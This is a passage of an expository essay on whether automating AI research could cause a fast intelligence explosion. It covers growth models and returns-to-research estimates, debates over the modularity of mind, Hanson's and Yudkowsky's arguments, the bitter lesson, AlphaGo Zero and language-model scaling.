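In these models, $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

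If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many computers there are and how efficiently the software uses them. With a fixed number of computers, doubling the efficiency doubles the labour, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows if $\lambda$ is smaller. Researchers usually express this condition as the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, the returns to research effort, with a threshold of 1.

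Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though they describe the uncertainty as substantial. They calculate that if $r$ stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

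How much a ceiling matters depends on whether $r$ is 1.2 or 1.9. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $r$ is 1.2, software has to become ten billion times more efficient before progress is ten times faster. If $r$ is 1.9, it has to become only about 3,300 times more efficient. A ceiling at a million times today's efficiency would therefore prevent a tenfold acceleration if $r$ is 1.2, but not if it is 1.9.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered whether this kind of feedback would make progress accelerate once AI did all the research. In a second Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden asked how far the acceleration would go, which required an assumption about the ceiling. They guessed that software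 efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before reaching its limits. If efficiency triples every year, that is roughly 13 to 34 years of progress.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns to research fall as software approaches the limit, so progress can accelerate at first and slow down later. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These judgements depend on very uncertain inputs, particularly the distance to the limit, which nobody has measured.

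A limit that reduces returns in this way can matter much earlier than the ceiling in the logistic equation. Suppose $r$ starts at 1.2 and falls by the same amount with every tenfold gain in efficiency, reaching zero after eleven orders of magnitude. Then $r$ drops below 1 after less than two orders of magnitude, and progress slows from then on. If $r$ starts at 1.9, the acceleration lasts for about five orders of magnitude. In the logistic equation, a ceiling eleven orders of magnitude away would have no noticeable effect at either point. So even a distant ceiling hinders fast takeoff unless returns stay high until the system gets close to it.

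The equations also treat improvement as continuous, while real systems improve in rounds. Growth can be very fast even if the rounds never get shorter. For example, if every round took three months and the four rounds in a year multiplied ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, ability would rise 1,024-fold that year.

### Steady progress since 2024

So far, overall progress in AI looks steady. The highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, having risen more slowly before spring 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

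Growth in the usual inputs is enough to explain this. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that the index rises by 6.5 points whenever training compute multiplies by about 2.7, so a tenfold increase adds 15 points. They report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and they cite an estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. If better algorithms count as much as extra computing power, the two trends should together add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has gained. The relationship between computing power and the index has also stayed close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, and it shows no sign of a nearby ceiling.

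In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam considers the lack of acceleration in AI progress and reads AI's results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop already operating, but weaker evidence about the next few years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can happen without self-amplification. Laboratories that share improvements may together pass the threshold for self-amplification even if none would alone.

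Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to measure the feedback itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is

$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

where $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch's index. They take $r$ to be about 1, because both research effort and algorithmic efficiency seem to have tripled each year. The condition then requires each point to add at least 15% to research effort.

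Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the earlier model's release didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a later Anthropic survey, engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Producing more code also doesn't increase research effort proportionally, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

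But small changes to the assumptions can reverse this result. If $r$ were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues report, the threshold would fall to about 8%, below the estimate of 9%. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added about 17%. But if the true gain was only twofold, the average was about 4%.

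Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point on research is increasing. In a 2026 note published by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also think AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably getting closer to it.

One reason growth may stop short of the ceiling is that the easiest improvements run out first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers say that AI agents already contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. A burst of improvements might then end quickly, even if human researchers could still find better ones.

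Computing power for experiments may be a bigger obstacle. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. This obstacle mostly disappears if small experiments reliably show what will work at a larger scale. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but nobody knows whether they can do so for most improvements.

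Even the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate would take about a year and a half, so on Bostrom's timescale it fits a moderate takeoff better than a fast one. A takeoff within days would need much shorter rounds of improvement than today's, since one large training run can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the rounds by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go.

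## Whether the human mind is made of modules

In the growth models, AI software has a single efficiency that research can raise, but according to the modularity argument, a mind can't be improved all at once. Much of the evidence for this comes from the human mind, which psychologists and philosophers have often described as a collection of modules. But they use "module" in several senses, and only some kinds of module would be an obstacle to fast takeoff.

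### Fodor's nine features

The philosopher Jerry Fodor started the modern debate in 1983 with his book *The Modularity of Mind*. He described nine features of modules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains. The table shows how they apply to the system that lets people understand speech.

| Feature | Example from speech |
|---|---|
| Narrow domain | The system handles speech and little else |
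| Mandatory operation | An English speaker can't hear English as mere noise |
| Limited access from outside | The listener is aware of the meaning but not of the steps that led to it |
| Speed | People can repeat speech as they hear it, about a quarter of a second behind |
| Encapsulation | The system uses the sounds and its own knowledge of the language, and nothing else the listener knows |
| Shallow outputs | It delivers what the speaker said, without the conclusions a listener might draw |
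| Fixed place in the brain | It relies on particular regions, such as Broca's area |
| Characteristic breakdown | Brain damage can remove complex grammar and spare other abilities |
| Characteristic development | Children say single words at about 12 months and use complex grammar at about 24 |

A module needs most of the nine features to a significant degree, but not all of them. Encapsulation matters most to Fodor, and the standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after you measure them, because your visual system can't use what you learned.

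Even perception may be less encapsulated than Fodor thought. In one experiment, a cough replaced the first sound of a word ending in "-eel". Listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence was about an axle and "peel" if it was about an orange, so the meaning of the whole sentence seems to have affected what they heard. Other apparent examples have turned out to involve judgement rather than perception. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target said it was further away than people who had thrown a light one, but the difference disappeared when researchers asked only how far away it looked.

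Fodor thought that reasoning, planning and deciding what to believe are not modular. Anything a person knows might be relevant to anything else. Even botany could bear on astronomy if somebody found the connection. How strongly we should believe something also depends on how simple and plausible our beliefs are as a whole. A system that can consult only its own small store of information can't take account of such connections or of our beliefs as a whole.

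Fodor's theory gives little support to the argument against fast takeoff. Designing AI consists mostly of reasoning, planning and judging evidence, which he assigns to a general system rather than to modules. A weakness in a perceptual module such as hearing might therefore not make an AI any worse at designing its successor.

### Massive modularity

In the 1990s, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby extended the idea of modules to the whole mind, a view now called massive modularity. They compared the mind to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers", each evolved to solve a problem our ancestors faced. Their examples include recognising faces, finding the way home and detecting cheats. The psychologist Steven Pinker added modules for intuitive mechanics, biology and psychology, and compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife.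 The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed modules the size of a single concept. In *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, he recalls that even Tooby gently warned him against going too far.

These modules can't have all of Fodor's features, since reasoning is often slow and draws on many kinds of knowledge. In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Carruthers starts with a much looser definition of a module, an "isolable functional sub-component". His example is a hi-fi system whose tape deck works without its CD player. He lets modules share parts and use some, but not all, of the information elsewhere in the mind.

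Under such a loose definition, a module can affect everything a mind does. Sperber describes a device that takes any two beliefs of the form "p" and "if p, then q" and concludes "q". He considers it a perfect module because it never checks whether the rest of the mind already knows that "q" is false. Fodor says it isn't a module because it works on any subject. Whether or not it counts as a module, making it more reliable would improve reasoning on every subject.

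A mind made of modules also needs a way to combine information from them. Carruthers thinks language does this, and cites experiments in which researchers showed a rat some food in one corner of a rectangular box and then disoriented it. The rat searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one equally often. Both corners have the same arrangement of long and short walls, and the rat ignored the smells and wall patterns that distinguished them. Children under six or seven made the same mistake in a rectangular room with one coloured wall. Adults used the colour, even while repeating a rhythm, but not while repeating speech.

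Amy Learmonth and colleagues later found that young children did use the coloured wall if the room was larger. That is hard to explain if a child's mind cannot combine information about shape and colour. Without this finding, the earlier result would be good evidence that language joins the two.

### The arguments from evolution

Cosmides and Tooby have two main arguments for massive modularity, which the philosopher Richard Samuels calls the optimality argument and the solvability argument in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (1998).

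The optimality argument is that specialised designs outperform general ones, much as Kelly says of machines. Choosing food and choosing a mate require different methods, so natural selection should have favoured a separate mechanism for each. Carruthers compares the mind with the body, where nobody expects one organ to do the work of both the heart and the liver.

The solvability argument is that a mind with only general mechanisms couldn't have survived. To learn from mistakes, it would have to know what counts as a mistake, and this differs from problem to problem. For example, a general learner that discovered how people have children might try to have sex at every opportunity, including with close relatives, which tends to produce unhealthy children.

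Some useful facts are also impossible to learn in a lifetime. Natural selection favours helping a relative when

$$C < rB$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ is the benefit to the relative and $r$ is how closely they are related, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Both $C$ and $B$ are changes in the chance of having offspring. Nobody can find out by watching a cousin whether they have helped that cousin by the right amount.

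Finally, a general mechanism would have too many possibilities to consider. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion possible versions. A person who didn't know which ones to ignore would starve or be eaten by a lion before finding a good one.

### Samuels's library

Samuels replies that the specialised equipment could be knowledge instead of machinery. In what he calls the Library Model, people are born with a lot of information about particular subjects and reason from it using a few general mechanisms. A general reasoner could know from birth that incest is a mistake, roughly how much to help a cousin and which options to ignore. Cosmides and Tooby's arguments count against a mind that starts out blank and treats every problem alike, but not against a general reasoner born with this knowledge.

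This is a strong objection, and it matters for takeoff because if the mind applies a general ability to separate bodies of knowledge, someone has to produce the knowledge for each subject, but improving the general ability improves performance in all of them.

It is hard to distinguish the two theories using evidence about particular disorders. In one test, Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, and Anne moves it. A child who understands other minds will say that Sally will look where she left it. Most four-year-olds pass, but many autistic adolescents and adults with normal IQs have difficulty. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, usually pass despite IQs in the 50s and 60s.

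Autism seems to damage a module for understanding other people that Williams syndrome spares. But Samuels points out that autism could instead damage a body of knowledge. People with Williams syndrome also fail harder tests about other minds, which makes sense if their knowledge is intact but they have to apply it with weakened general reasoning.

### Woodward and Cowie's objections

The philosophers James Woodward and Fiona Cowie argue in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules* that natural selection usually adapts what already exists rather than building a new device for each new problem. Feathers, for example, evolved to keep animals warm and only later helped them fly. The mind also reuses its parts. Judging distance takes several mechanisms, some of which may also help people recognise objects. Listing the problems people can solve therefore doesn't identify the mind's parts.

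Woodward and Cowie also doubt that specialized mental mechanisms always work better than general ones. The climate and society of early humans changed a lot, and an animal in changing conditions may do better with a flexible mind than with a set of fixed solutions.

Massive modularity also has difficulty explaining coordination. If many modules contribute to a decision, something has to judge which of their outputs matter and what to do about them. A system that can do this for any decision looks less like a module than like the general reasoner that massive modularity was supposed to replace. Sperber thinks the mind can manage without a coordinator, because modules compete for limited resources, which tend to go to the most relevant information. If you see a wet street, for example, you normally conclude that it has rained, unless you remember that the council washes the street on the first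 of the month. He admits that this idea is vague.

Woodward and Cowie argue that evolutionary psychologists often find evidence for a module in a weak sense and then assume one in a strong sense. For example, people do better at a logic puzzle when it is about catching someone who breaks a social bargain, and Cosmides and Tooby infer from this that the mind has a module for detecting cheats. But the experiment shows only that people reason differently about different subjects, not that a separate mechanism causes the difference or that people are born with one.

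The objection most relevant to takeoff is that the parts of the brain tend to change size together. If modules evolved separately, natural selection must have been able to enlarge one without the others. In 1995, Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared the brains of 131 mammal species and found that the size of the whole brain predicts the size of most of its parts. Evolution may therefore have enlarged many parts at once by changing how the entire brain grows. Other biologists have since found groups of connected regions that changed size together while the rest of the brain did not, so separate evolution is possible to some extent. Even so, we can't assume that our ancestors could become more intelligent only through a long series of separate improvements.

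### Evidence from brain injuries

Brain injuries can remove very specific abilities. Some patients can see objects clearly but not their movement, and others can't recognise faces. Chris Hallquist's *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a forum post, quotes the neurologist Oliver Sacks on a patient who described a glove as a continuous surface with five pouches and couldn't say what it was for. People with damage to Broca's area may understand speech but struggle to produce it. Those with damage to Wernicke's area may speak fluent, grammatical nonsense, often without noticing.

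Surgeons find similar specialisation when they stimulate the brains of epileptic patients with small electric currents. Stimulating a particular spot might make a patient feel something in the left foot, and that spot is in much the same place in everyone.

The evidence for modules is much better for perception, movement and language than for reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, patients who reason badly about social bargains also have other social difficulties, so they may not have lost a single, separate ability. Carruthers mentions a man who lost almost all his grammar but could still find the fault in a complicated machine. This shows that someone can reason with almost no grammar, but not that reasoning itself has separate parts.

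Brain regions known for one job often have others. The area known for responding to faces also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area helps people recognise actions. Brain regions also communicate a great deal with each other. A map of the macaque visual system shows 197 links among 32 areas of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), about 40% of the possible pairs.

A brain region can also be specialised for a task it didn't evolve to do. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so we can't have evolved a reading module. Yet damage to a small area on the underside of the left hemisphere can leave people unable to read although they can still speak and write. The area is in roughly the same place in readers of English and Chinese. It must have become specialised through learning, and its location probably depends on which other regions it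 connects to. So neither a specific loss after an injury nor a consistent location proves that a module is innate.

Faces are a less clear case. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing any faces didn't develop the usual face areas, although they did develop areas for hands. But in 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that the human face area responds when people blind from birth feel models of faces. People evidently don't need to see faces to develop this area, but these participants had felt faces before, so learning may still have been necessary.

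### Rewired brains

If evolution gave each region of the cortex its own program, a region shouldn't be able to do another's job. Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this on newborn ferrets. They removed some of the usual targets of the nerves from the eye and cut off the auditory system's normal input. The nerves from the eye then grew into the auditory pathway, so the auditory cortex received visual signals.

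Neurons in the ferrets' auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do, though their arrangement was less orderly. The researchers then rewired only one side of the brain in some ferrets and trained them to go one way for a light and the other way for a sound. During training, the light reached only the normal side of the brain. When the researchers later showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned to go for a light. They had apparently seen it with their auditory cortex, although vision on that side was less sharp.

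People born blind provide similar evidence without surgery. Woodward and Cowie note that these people read Braille using brain regions that normally process vision. When Leonardo Cohen and colleagues briefly disrupted these regions with magnetic pulses in 1997, blind people made mistakes reading Braille, but sighted people could still identify raised letters by touch. A woman blind from birth also lost her ability to read Braille after strokes damaged the same regions.

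These results fit the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's 1978 suggestion that every region of the cortex does the same basic computation on different inputs. He had noticed that the cortex has much the same layers and columns of cells everywhere. The uniformity is only approximate, since the layer that receives most signals from the senses is thick in visual cortex and very thin in motor cortex.

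A 2025 study of mouse visual cortex gave this idea some support. The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. Neurons that respond to similar features tended to connect to each other, both within and between visual areas. Artificial neural networks trained on a simple task developed the same tendency, so a general learning process could produce it. But the map covers only vision, so it can't show whether regions with other functions follow the same rule.

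Other recent work makes the brain look less flexible. In 2023, Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed ten classic studies of reorganised brains and argued that the regions had strengthened abilities they already had rather than acquired new ones. In 2025, Hunter Schone, Makin and colleagues reported on three people whose brains they had scanned before and after surgeons amputated an arm. The brain's map of the missing hand hardly changed, even after five years in one case, although textbooks said that the neighbouring region for the lips should take over the hand's region. This is good evidence that adult brains keep their layout, but it doesn't show how much of that layout people were born with.

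### Cannell's learning machine

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell proposes that nearly all of the mind's specialised abilities come from one general learning system. In his account, evolution supplied the learning rules, the rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else. He contrasts this with the view of the mind as "a crowded zoo" of evolved programs.

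One objection is that the brain may not be able to learn the way artificial networks do. These networks mostly use error backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to a mistake and adjusts it accordingly. Many scientists have considered this impossible in a brain since Francis Crick criticised the idea in 1989, but the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* says that researchers have long had proposals for how a brain could do it.

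*A Decade Later* (2025), a post by the company Cannell now runs, treats the success of deep learning as support for his essay. But that success is weaker evidence about brains than about machines, because evolution may have produced similar abilities in a different way.

Most of Carruthers's modules learn, which makes his theory closer to Cannell's than it first appears. He thinks evolution built many learning mechanisms, such as one for grammar and another for understanding people, while Cannell thinks one mechanism does nearly all the learning. Carruthers objects that a general learner should develop very differently in different surroundings, yet children everywhere acquire the same abilities on similar schedules. This is fair evidence that something innate guides development. But the innate part could be a shared brain layout and shared rewards rather than separate learning mechanisms,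 especially as all children grow up among people who talk.

Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the work of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who takes a middle position. He divides the brain into a learning system, which starts out much like an untrained neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering system, which sets its goals and rewards. This division allows for the many behaviours that animals don't have to learn, such as a newborn foal's walking, without requiring a separate innate mechanism for each kind of reasoning.

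### How much the genes can specify

In a live debate with Robin Hanson in June 2011, Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from the brain's apparent simplicity. He thought that because something so simple is so powerful, it probably involves a thousand deep mathematical insights into intelligence. As evidence of its simplicity, he said that the human genome has about 30,000 genes and 750 megabytes of DNA, at least 90% of it junk, and that the cortex has only 52 major areas on each side.

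Hallquist wrote his post partly to correct these remarks, and says the inference from simplicity to deep insights has several problems. His account of the brain also gives reason to doubt that it is simple. Neurons in the eye detect contrast because of how they connect to light receptors, and neurons in the visual cortex detect lines because of how they connect to contrast detectors. He thinks each region probably has its own wiring for its own job, and that the wiring in regions such as Broca's area is likely to be complicated. The number of areas would then be a poor measure of the brain's complexity. The figure of 52 is also out of date, since a 2016 map by Matthew Glasser and colleagues has 180 areas in each hemisphere.

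Hallquist acknowledges that some complicated wiring comes from learning. Researchers found a neuron in a patient's brain that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, a response the patient must have learned. But he argues that such neurons occur only in certain regions, so those regions must have some inherited structure suited to that kind of learning.

Yudkowsky's figures limit how much of the wiring can be innate. If 10% of the genome is useful, the useful part holds about 600 million bits. The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ connections, so that is only about six bits per million connections, even if the genes only built the brain. Genes therefore can't specify the connections one by one. They could still specify many modules through short rules that each lay down millions of connections, which is why Woodward and Cowie call a similar argument suggestive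 but not decisive.

The small genome is equally compatible with a thousand insights and with a few good learning rules. A thousand separate insights would support Hanson's position better than Yudkowsky's, because anyone building a mind would presumably have to find them one after another.

### Inherited and learned specialisation

Like a module, a chess grandmaster's skill is fast, automatic and limited to one subject, but it is learned. The same brain could have specialised in music or surgery, and a change that helped it learn faster might have helped with all three. If most of the mind's modules form this way, a person can have thousands of them without each having to be designed separately, and an improvement to the learning process can improve them all.

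Modules that evolved separately would be better evidence that engineers have to design a mind part by part. They wouldn't be conclusive, because a machine might learn what people inherit. But if evolution had needed a different learning mechanism for each subject, that would at least suggest that no single mechanism is good enough.

The evidence for innate modules is fairly good for the senses and for some of the drives and reflexes animals are born with, but it is disputed for language and thin for reasoning and planning, which matter most for designing AI. Samuels's library and Cannell's learning machine explain the known facts about reasoning and planning at least as well as innate modules do. Samuels's general reasoner still needs knowledge of each subject, and Cannell's general learner still needs experience of it. For example, a chess grandmaster who took up surgery would have to start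 almost from the beginning, even with an excellent ability to learn.

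## The argument that no single improvement can raise a mind of many parts

Robin Hanson's argument against fast takeoff doesn't depend on whether modules are innate or learned. It requires only that a mind has a great many of them and that each takes its own work to improve. He set it out most fully in 2014, after reading Bostrom's book, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
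2. Most tasks use many modules.
3. So a system that is much better at a wide range of tasks needs much better versions of thousands of modules.
4. A better architecture, meaning a better way of organising the modules, can't replace that work.
5. No single project can improve thousands of modules much faster than the rest of the world can.
6. So there will be no local explosion.

Hanson compares people who expect a local intelligence explosion to somebody in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith who builds an industry by himself and threatens the town with it. Real industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. The analogy works well against the idea of a lone genius with a secret program, but less well against that of a company that employs thousands of people and buys chips from the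 rest of the world. It also leaves out the possibility that an AI could help design its successor, which no steam engine did.

The second premise allows one module to serve many tasks. A carpenter can build a wardrobe and a table with the same saw, drill and screwdriver, and a better saw helps with both. The third premise therefore requires that the mind have many parts, that each part matter only a little, and that no common process make or improve them all.

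### Why Hanson expects no master theory

Hanson worked in AI research for nine years and never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. The performance of most big systems depended on getting many details right. His follow-up post, *Irreducible Detail*, gives a more general reason to expect this. In several fields, our best theories imply that there will never be an easy way to predict the details. Finance theory describes the overall spread of investment returns, but it also implies that hardly anybody can predict particular returns, because the ability would be worth so much. No general method breaks every code, so codebreakers have to know many specific things about codes and their weaknesses. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar, and that most of it comes from tools that each work only in some contexts.

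These examples support him less than he suggests. Markets and codes are hard to predict partly because other people are trying to outwit the predictor, and chemists face no such opponents. Even in cryptography, one discovery can apply to many codes. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large enough quantum computer break the main public-key codes that protect internet traffic.

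In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was worth almost two years of ordinary progress in algorithms. That is a large gain from one idea, and it helped with many tasks at once. But a two-year lead in algorithms wouldn't take a project from being less capable than one person to being more capable than the whole world.

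### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence that a few changes can improve a whole mind comes from human evolution. Human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees but have much the same parts. Yet only humans do chemistry and write software. Natural selection never favoured skill at either, so these abilities must be side effects of more general changes. Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, says that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic", so we can learn very little from the difference in brain size.

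Hanson agrees that the brains differ only modestly, but he attributes the gap between the species to culture. In a passage Muehlhauser reproduces, he says the new brain at first let humans innovate faster but didn't directly make them better at tasks. Humans then beat other primates mainly by sharing what they learned. He thinks sharing has a threshold, so a small difference between brains could have had enormous effects.

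A simple model shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose each generation invents $d$ new techniques and passes on a share $c$ of those it knows. The number of techniques $K$ then changes from one generation to the next by

$$K_{n+1} = cK_n + d$$

and settles at $d/(1-c)$. With ten inventions per generation, a species that passes on half of what it knows ends up with 20 techniques. One that passes on 90% ends up with 100, and one that passes on 99% ends up with 1,000. If nothing gets lost, the number grows for ever. The last species might be only slightly better at teaching and learning than the one before, and no better at inventing.

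Some experiments fit Hanson's account. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantities and causes, but they did about twice as well at tasks that involved learning from others or understanding what someone else wanted. The children's brains were still immature, though, so the results don't show that adults would have such a narrow advantage.

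Culture alone can't explain human intelligence either. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers, responded correctly to about 70% of several hundred unfamiliar spoken requests, slightly better than a two-year-old girl on the same test. The girl's language kept developing, but Kanzi's never came close to an adult human's. Something in the human brain lets people absorb culture on every subject, from cooking to law, and that ability is itself a broad gain from a modest change.

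Genetics doesn't settle how many changes were involved. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA. Roughly half of those changes happened in the human lineage, and most of them probably have no effect. The rest could include a few changes that affected the growth of the whole brain, thousands of small adjustments to separate parts, or both.

What matters for takeoff is whether the gain can happen again, and the two explanations differ on this. If humans crossed a threshold by learning to share knowledge, language models have already had most of the benefit, because they train on what humans wrote. But they may have a threshold of their own, because a program can copy a learned skill exactly, while a person can pass on only part of one. GPT-5 scored zero at retaining new information between sessions, so it couldn't build up knowledge this way. If millions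 of copies of a later system could each learn on the job and pool what they learned, the value of $c$ in the model would be close to 1.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues from 70 years of AI research that building in human knowledge usually helps at first, then holds progress back. In chess, programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned from pictures replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Search and learning won in the end because both keep improving as computers get faster.

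Sutton and Hanson agree about how complicated minds are. Sutton calls their contents "irredeemably complex", and he concludes that engineers should stop trying to write them down and build only methods that can discover the complexity. So even if Hanson is right that intelligence consists of a mass of detail, he could be wrong that somebody has to improve each detail separately.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that researchers still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. For example, people designed the image networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and other people labelled the pictures. That is true, but one such design works for cats, chairs and lorries, so it takes much less work than designing a detector for each.

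In 2011 Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously", which is close to half of Sutton's lesson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts this as one of his best predictions. AlexNet, the image recognition program that began the deep learning boom in 2012, was a fairly old kind of network that its designers had made much larger by running it on graphics chips. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996.

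Hanson was much less accurate about where an AI's knowledge would come from. He thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff have spent decades entering facts and rules into a database by hand, and he expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of Cyc was bogus, and today's leading systems don't use it. Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models have come much closer to this than he thought possible.

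The bitter lesson contradicts Hanson's claim that there is no one place to improve intelligence, since more computing power improves many abilities at once. But it only weakly supports the idea of a local explosion. A project with a tiny share of the world's resources also has a tiny share of its computers, and buying more is slow and hard to hide. Such a project would have to use its computers far more efficiently than anyone else, so the argument still depends on whether a few discoveries could make that possible.

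### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had trained first on human games and used separate networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, while AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both.

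Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program became simpler and stronger at the same time, although Hanson had doubted that architecture mattered much. It also played better after DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go theory, whereas Yudkowsky understands Hanson to say that large stores of accumulated knowledge prevent rapid gains.

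Hanson replied that a program that relies mainly on one simple tool is weak evidence about how complicated a broadly capable system must be. The best evidence is the complexity of systems that already do many things well, most obviously the human brain.

Hanson is right that Go is too narrow, and too easy to practise, to settle that question. But DeepMind's measurements support Yudkowsky on architecture, at least in this game. Switching to a residual network, a newer type, raised the program's rating by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. By the usual formula, a player with a 600-point advantage scores about 97%.

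The same decisions illustrate Hanson's point about sharing, because the improvements were large but didn't stay inside one project. Researchers at Microsoft had invented residual networks for recognising images and published the design in 2015. DeepMind then published its own method, and in May 2018 Facebook released a program based on that method, which beat top professionals.

DeepMind soon used almost the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi. The program trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so its skill at Go didn't help it at chess. If Hanson's argument held, engineers would have to improve the Go player and the chess player separately, but an improvement to their shared learning procedure could improve both.

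### One procedure, many skills

Language models, unlike Go programs, can show whether one procedure can produce many different skills in the same system. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out in a comment under Yudkowsky's post that much of what Yudkowsky wrote there about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI trained a standard transformer on a huge amount of text, and it beat many specialised programs at their own tasks.

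GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, was trained only to predict the next token. Nobody wrote an arithmetic module for it, yet after seeing a few worked examples it could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. A version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time. The larger version was also better at translation, answering factual questions and many other tasks, and OpenAI didn't have to improve these abilities one at a time.

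The training program can be very short. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published code that can reproduce the smallest GPT-2 model, with about 300 lines to define the network and another 300 to train it. The finished network has 124 million parameters, so nearly all of its complexity comes from the data rather than from the programmer. This is strong evidence against the third step of Hanson's argument, at least if that step means that engineers must design thousands of modules.

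However, building a leading model takes much more than 600 lines of code. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes training on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly half of them general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% languages other than English. Meta then worked separately on code, mathematics, long documents, tool use, factual accuracy and several other abilities. It kept a fairly standard transformer and attributed the gains mainly to better data and larger scale, which is close to what Hanson predicted about architecture and detail.

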